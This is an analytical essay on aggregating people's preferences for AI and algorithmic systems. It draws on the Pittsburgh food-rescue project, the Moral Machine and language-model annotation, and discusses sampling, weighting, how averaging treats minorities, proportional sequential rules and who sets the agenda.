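Aggregation is hardest when people hold values they refuse to trade off against others. One person may think that nobody should ever pollute beyond a certain level, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. Their scores would be infinite in opposite directions, so their sum would be undefined. A Borda count avoids infinite scores by treating both views as ordinary rankings, but then an absolute prohibition counts for no more than a mild preference.

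### Contributors, users and everyone else

The people who supply the judgements are often not the people who use the system or live with its decisions.

| | Food rescue in Pittsburgh | Moral Machine | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Staff, donors, volunteers and employees of recipient organisations | Visitors to a website | Annotators, often hired through crowdwork platforms |
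| Users | Dispatchers | Owners and passengers of driverless cars | People who ask the model questions |
| Others affected | Clients who eat the food | Pedestrians and other road users | People affected by what users do with the answers |
| General public | Residents of the region | Everyone in a country that allows the cars | Everyone in a society where the model is common |

In Pittsburgh, employees of the recipient organisations answered on behalf of their clients. Baum calls this measurement by proxy, and discusses it mainly for those who cannot answer, such as future generations. The clients could have answered, but there were reasons not to ask them, including the long sessions and their privacy. Employees also see many clients and may know of needs that a single client doesn't.

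However, a pantry director has an interest in keeping that pantry supplied, even if people could more easily get food elsewhere. A client might care whether a pantry is open after work or near a bus stop, and neither was among the eight features. The charity could cheaply test how well the proxies represent clients by giving a few dozen clients some of the same comparisons and checking how often the employees' models predict their answers.

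The Moral Machine had far more contributors, but they selected themselves by visiting a website, where they judged dilemmas in sessions of 13. The project's paper, *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018), reported that most users were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Many of the dilemmas concerned children and older people, so a fairly narrow age group was deciding whether to save people younger or older than themselves. Children under 15 make up about a quarter of the world's population, according to Baum, but systems that collect preferences usually leave them out.

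A large sample does not correct this. If young men are more willing than other people to sacrifice the old, adding another million young men would only make the estimate of their view more precise. Preferences can also differ between countries. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) cites work by Pugnetti and Schläpfer in which Swiss residents had different preferences about driverless-car ethics from people in other countries.

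### Who supplies the preferences for language models

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, published in May 2026, describes the people who usually judge a language model's answers as paid workers, who may be laypeople or experts depending on the task. They are usually not a sample of the model's users or of the public. Developers pool these workers' choices, which resolves disagreements only implicitly. The paper criticises current methods for neglecting representativeness and treating disagreement as noise.

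Public datasets vary greatly in whom they include. Community Alignment, released in 2025, was designed for breadth and has annotators from five countries, but it still leaves out most of the world's languages and cultures. The 2026 experiment on user heterogeneity trained its pooled model on the choices of only 21 workers.

Choosing whose answers to keep can change the result, as it did in tests that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports, where the least consistent people were dropped. Using such a filter is a decision about whose preferences count, though a developer may regard it as routine quality control. If people answering in a second language are less consistent, the filter will remove more of them.

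These results do not show how much a different panel would change a commercial chatbot. A developer could find out by training one reward model on its usual annotators and another on a random sample of users, then counting the prompts for which the two models score different answers highest. The chatbot also affects people who do not use it, so the developer would need a third panel to learn what the public thinks.

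### How much each person should count

Once designers know who is in the sample, they have to decide how much each person's view should count. Equal votes are the easiest to defend because nobody has to judge whose opinion is worth more. Social choice theorists call the requirement to treat all voters equally anonymity. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* questions whether it always suits AI systems, since people may deserve more say when a system affects them more. Anonymity is also a weak requirement, because a system that ignores everyone's preferences satisfies it.

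Giving every contributor an equal vote favours whichever group has the most contributors. Weighting contributors by their group's share of the population corrects for this. If older people make up 40% of a town but only 10 of 100 contributors, each older contributor gets a weight of 4 and each younger one a weight of 0.67, so that the two groups count for 40% and 60%. The weighted result is less precise because ten people now carry 40% of the weight, and the 100 answers hold only about as much information as 50 equally weighted ones.

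People may also disagree about which population the ranking should represent. An international system could give each person the same weight, which favours large countries, or each country the same weight, which gives people in small countries more influence. Baum compares the second approach to the United States Senate, where every state has two members regardless of its population.

One reason to weight votes by stake is that a decision may be trivial for one person and vital for another. Suppose 20 of a town's 100 residents own driverless cars and want them to go fast, while the other 80 want them to go slowly. An equal vote goes 80 to 20 against speed. If each owner has five times as much at stake as each of the others, the weighted vote goes 100 to 80 in favour. But people's choices don't show how one person's stake compares with another's, so the number five can't be derived from them,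 and everyone has a reason to exaggerate their own stake. Rough categories are easier to defend, since few people would deny that someone who depends on donated food has more at stake than someone who gives away surplus bread.

Participants in Pittsburgh gave the staff 46% of the votes, mainly because of what the staff know. Staff know which deliveries are likely to fail, and a system that ignored this could send food to places that cannot receive it. But knowing how long a drive takes does not make them experts on how much extra driving is justified to reach a poor neighbourhood. A charity could use the staff's knowledge to estimate facts such as driving times and the risk of a failed delivery, but give the staff's votes no extra weight in judging the trade-off.

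*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* proposes that a deliberative council, advised by experts, could set the weights. The Pittsburgh project did something similar by averaging the weights that participants proposed. Both approaches make the weights less arbitrary, but someone still has to choose the council, and the absent clients in Pittsburgh had no say in the weights either.

### What reweighting cannot do

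Weighting can only change how much the views already in the sample count. If none of the ten older contributors uses a wheelchair, we can't learn what older wheelchair users want by giving each contributor a weight of 4. Weighting by age works to the extent that the older people who took part resemble those who did not, but volunteers may be healthier, better educated or more interested in the subject.

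Leaving a group out of the sample can change which option appears to have majority support. Suppose 55% of a sample prefers the pantry, but the sample includes nobody from a group that makes up 20% of the population. Overall support for the pantry could be anywhere from 44%, if everyone in the missing group opposes it, to 64%, if they all support it. Any estimate between those limits depends on an assumption about the missing group's preferences.

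Simulating the people missing from the sample does not solve the problem, because the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested were less accurate for people with less education or income, who are often the ones missing. The only reliable remedy is to recruit some of the missing people, perhaps through organisations they trust, and to ask them which features the survey has left out before asking them to compare anything. Otherwise they can judge the options only by features that other people thought important.

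### How averaging treats a minority

A minority can be sampled in its correct proportion and still get less than its share of the decisions. Feffer and colleagues studied what happens when designers average people's weights, as in the Moral Machine system. They imagined a population of two groups, with identical weights within each group and every person's weights scaled to length one. They also assumed that the differences between alternatives point in every direction equally often. They then asked how often the averaged weights give the minority's preferred choice when the groups disagree.

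Suppose 60 contributors care only about short drives and 40 care only about need. Their weights on closeness and need are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.6, 0.4). The groups disagree whenever one organisation is closer and the other is needier. The average weights rank the needier organisation higher, as the minority prefers, only if the gap in need is more than one and a half times the gap in closeness, which happens in 37% of these disagreements.

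The calculation uses angles. If θ is the angle between the two groups' weights, and φ is the angle between the majority's weights and the average, the minority wins a share φ/θ of the disputes. For a minority with a share α of the population,

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

In the example, θ is 90° and φ is 33.7°. The table applies the same formula to groups that disagree more or less.

| Angle between the groups' weights | Pairs they disagree about | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
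|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 40% | 20% |
| 90° | 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% | 6% |
| 170° | 94% | 11% | 2% |

Averaging gives the minority nearly its full share when the groups mostly agree, but very little when they are almost opposed. Opposite weights cancel out, and what remains points in the majority's direction.

Strategic answers make this worse. The 60 contributors could claim to dislike sending food to needy places by reporting weights of about 0.75 on closeness and −0.67 on need. The average would then be about 0.45 on closeness and 0 on need, so the closer organisation would always win. The other 40 could do no better than report their honest weights.

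Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always get exactly its own preferences in this way, whatever the minority reports. The majority therefore wins every dispute in any pure Nash equilibrium, where each group reports one set of weights and neither can gain by changing it. No such equilibrium exists if the groups are close in size and nearly opposed. For a 40% minority, one exists only when the angle between the groups' true weights is below about 138°. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that people would not need to conspire, because each would have the same reason to exaggerate.

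The result for honest groups is more relevant to the Moral Machine than the result for strategic ones, because its visitors judged dilemmas out of curiosity and could not see the average that a strategic group would try to move. A charity with two well-known camps and published weights would be more exposed to strategic answers. Members of real groups also differ from one another, and real alternatives do not differ equally in all directions, so the percentages illustrate a tendency and are not forecasts.

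Some methods are harsher on the minority than averaging. If the same 100 people voted on each pair of organisations, the 60 would win every dispute without lying. The same would happen if the designers took the median weight on each feature, since more than half of the people share the same weights. A random dictatorship would let the minority decide 40% of disputes on average, but Feffer and colleagues report the complaint that it leaves momentous decisions too much to chance. With a long list of organisations, a Borda count may find one that both groups rank highly, but it does not guarantee either group a share of the decisions.

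### Sharing decisions over time

A charity that makes thousands of decisions can satisfy different people on different occasions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* studies rules for doing this when each voter approves one or more alternatives in every round. The basic requirement is that if 40% of the voters agree in every round, they should be satisfied with at least 40% of the decisions. A stronger version also protects groups that agree only some of the time. If the 40% agree on five of ten donations, they are entitled to at least two.

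Suppose there are ten donations to allocate, and six contributors always approve the nearest organisation while four always approve the neediest. Choosing the more popular option each time sends all ten donations to the nearest organisation. Sequential Phragmén, a rule adapted from a method that Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing members of the Swedish parliament, divides the donations between the two groups' choices. Each decision creates a load of one, which the rule divides among the people who approved the chosen alternative. The rule picks the alternative that would leave its supporters with the lowest load, so people who recently got their choice are less likely to get it next time.

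| Donation | Load per supporter if the nearest wins | Load per supporter if the neediest wins | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | Nearest |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | Neediest |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Nearest |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Nearest (tie) |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | Neediest |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.75 | Nearest |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.75 | Neediest |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.00 | Nearest |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Nearest (tie) |
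| 10 | 1.17 | 1.00 | Neediest |

The six contributors get six donations and the four get four. The Method of Equal Shares reaches the same totals by giving each person an equal budget to spend on decisions they approve. The larger group can split the price among more people, so it wins the first six donations and then runs out of money. The neediest organisation would have to wait until the seventh donation. Using this method also requires knowing in advance how many decisions there will be.

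Proportional Approval Voting decides all ten donations together. A person's first satisfactory decision is worth 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and the rule chooses the sequence with the highest total. It again gives a split of six to four. It has the strongest guarantees of the three, but it requires everyone's preferences for every round before the first decision. A charity doesn't know what donors will offer next month, so Sequential Phragmén suits it best, even though that rule's guarantee is weaker. In one of the paper's examples, six of ten voters agree on an alternative in all ten rounds, but each of them approves only five of the decisions.

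The paper tested the rules on the Moral Machine data, with models of 197 countries as the voters. It created 100 rounds of 100 alternatives each, chosen to produce disagreement because most countries had similar preferences among randomly chosen ones. For comparison, it trained a pooled model on 100 answers from each country.

The pooled model made the same decision as simple approval voting in 84% of rounds. Although every country contributed the same number of answers, the model therefore mostly followed the most popular view instead of producing a proportional compromise. The proportional rules distributed satisfaction much more equally and left countries near the bottom more satisfied. This is good evidence that balanced data alone does not protect minorities, but the size of the benefit from proportional rules is uncertain because the test selected for disagreement, gave every country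 one vote whatever its population, and used the same fitted models to cast votes and measure satisfaction.

The paper also applied the rules to real votes on offices and ballot initiatives in US elections, including 41 groups of voters in Shasta County, California. The results were similar. Proportional Approval Voting spread satisfaction more equally than choosing the most popular option on each issue, with almost no loss in average satisfaction.

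Proportional rules also have drawbacks. They count decisions without considering how much each one matters, so a minority could get its four donations when there is only bread to give away, while the majority gets the donations of meat. The paper suggests weighting issues by importance as an extension. Designers also have to decide how many organisations in a person's predicted ranking to count as approved. No proportional rule is strategyproof. For example, someone may do better by withholding approval from an organisation that is sure to win, because they avoid the load and have more influence over the next decision.

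Taking turns also means that two identical donations can go to different places. That is acceptable for food, since spreading it around is one of the aims. Taking turns would be much harder to justify after a car accident, because the relatives of a dead pedestrian would learn that the choice depended on which group's turn it was to decide.

### The argument for letting the aggregate decide

Supporters of virtual democracy need both a fair method of counting and a reason why anyone should accept the result. Their argument is as follows.

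1. Nobody can give the designers a moral truth that everyone accepts.
2. The people affected by a decision should therefore make it.
3. Fitted models can speak for these people when it is impractical to ask them each time.
4. The combined preferences of the models should therefore guide the system.

People disagree about how far it is worth driving to reach a needy family, and designers have no special authority to settle the question. Baum replies that designers cannot avoid taking a position. Different choices of standing (whose views count), measurement and aggregation lead to different results, so society has no single view to discover. Designers who ask the public still make ethical choices, but at an earlier stage.

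A defender can accept this and say that choices about procedure are easier to justify in public than choices about individual outcomes. That seems right for a food charity, where people can understand and dispute the list of participants. But without more argument, the defender cannot then also claim that crowds give morally better answers. As Baum points out, "better" requires a standard that did not come from the crowd, and under the first premise, the designers have no such standard.

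Voting also differs from a person's moral reasoning because it combines people's judgements rather than moral considerations. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish moral aggregation, which deals with conflicting values and uncertain facts, from social aggregation, which deals with differences between people. Counting contributors' votes is social aggregation, so it cannot supply a consideration that all of them have overlooked.

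People can disagree about many questions while firm limits apply to others. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving stated in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age or sex in an unavoidable accident, whatever the public prefers. Most defenders of voting accept some such limits, as elected parliaments do under a constitution. Lee and colleagues imposed one when they left out details that might suggest clients' race. Designers can protect rights by removing options or features before the vote, so that no majority can restore them. Someone must then decide which rights count, and that decision needs a justification other than the vote it restricts.

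**Affected people should decide.** The procedural case for this premise is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The premise supports a system only to the extent that its contributors are the people affected. In Pittsburgh they partly were, since volunteers do the driving and recipient organisations handle the food. The premise gives almost no support to a system based on the preferences of whoever visited a website.

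Some of those affected cannot take part. Baum argues that people generally value future generations less than themselves, so future people will receive little weight unless designers give them standing from the start. Their representatives would have to guess what they want. The case for counting these guesses depends on a view about what is owed to future people, and present voters may not share that view.

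Critics also object that people may do the work of participating without gaining any power. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* describes people who provide data through online reviews, location records or the puzzles that websites use to detect bots. They often don't realise they are contributing, and they get no payment or influence over how the system works. Paid annotators know they are working, but they typically judge answers without any say in what the product is for. The parents Robertson and Salehi describe, who could rank schools but not improve them, had a similar complaint.

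Limited influence is better than none if it is real and participants know its limits, but not if an operator uses the number of participants to deflect criticism. People who had no control over the important decisions then seem to have approved them. An operator can reduce this danger by saying in advance which decisions participants will make and which they will not.

A model that votes on a person's behalf can predict most of their choices and still be wrong about the case that matters to them. The model that predicted only 56% of the Pittsburgh volunteer's test answers barely represented that person. But accuracy alone doesn't make a model someone's representative. A voter who can't attend a meeting may give a proxy vote to an associate, whom the voter has chosen and can instruct or replace. A company that builds an accurate model of somebody without asking can predict that person's vote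 but doesn't have permission to cast it.

Consent was strongest in Pittsburgh, where contributors knew the purpose, and those who stayed inspected two models and chose one. It was weaker for the eight who left early, whose models stayed in the system. Moral Machine visitors answered questions on a site that studied moral judgement, but doing so did not amount to agreeing to vote in every future accident. At a minimum, consent to being modelled should cover the decisions on which the model will vote, and people should be able to correct or withdraw their model and be asked for consent again after a set time.

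Designers might try to do better by modelling what people would want after careful reflection, as some proposals for highly capable AI do. Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's values, since philosophers sometimes follow an intuition to an extreme conclusion that most people would reject. The method also makes consent harder, because people may not recognise the idealised view as their own.

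Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion that the aggregate should guide the system would not determine which ranking to use. Borda, Copeland, averaging and proportional rules are all defensible ways to combine the same preferences, and they can send the food to different places. The argument gives a designer good reason to consult the people affected and take their answers seriously, but it does not by itself justify using one formula's output to overrule an objection.

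That authority can be stronger when the stakes are low, decisions are frequent and people can reverse mistakes. If a donation goes to the wrong pantry, people can make a better choice the next day. Feffer and colleagues give a reason for more caution with decisions that cannot be undone. They think better voting rules alone cannot reconcile conflicting values, and they recommend channels for debate alongside the vote, which would let a minority try to persuade others as well as be counted.

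### Who sets the agenda

People can vote on every decision and still have little control if someone else chose the questions. The Democracy Levels framework gives one way to describe this. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* explains that the framework distinguishes levels of participation, from minimal consultation to substantive collective control, but does not specify which decisions people should make democratically.

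The May 2026 paper tries to answer that question by following a system's development from start to finish. The first collective decision is whether to build the system for that purpose at all. Later ones include which data to collect, how to label it, what the system should optimise, and whether the finished version is good enough to use. Developers can easily dismiss public views on technical choices as infeasible, so the paper suggests that they first list the designs that would work, then let people choose among them or rule out any they find unacceptable.

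Approval can be conditional. For software that screens job applications, people might agree to its use only if tests show sufficiently little bias. They would vote on which measures of bias to use, then on a threshold for each. The paper proposes setting each threshold at the median vote to limit the effect of extreme or strategic answers.

By this standard, the Pittsburgh contributors controlled much of the process but did not set its agenda. They chose their models, proposed the voting weights and discussed the voting rule. The researchers defined the goals and selected the eight features from earlier interviews. The published account describes no vote on whether an algorithm was the right way to address the uneven distribution of food, or on the conditions under which the charity should stop using one. The charity could have asked participants both questions at the first session, before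 anyone compared two organisations, and offered alternatives such as a rule for recruiting more volunteers or donors in poorer areas.
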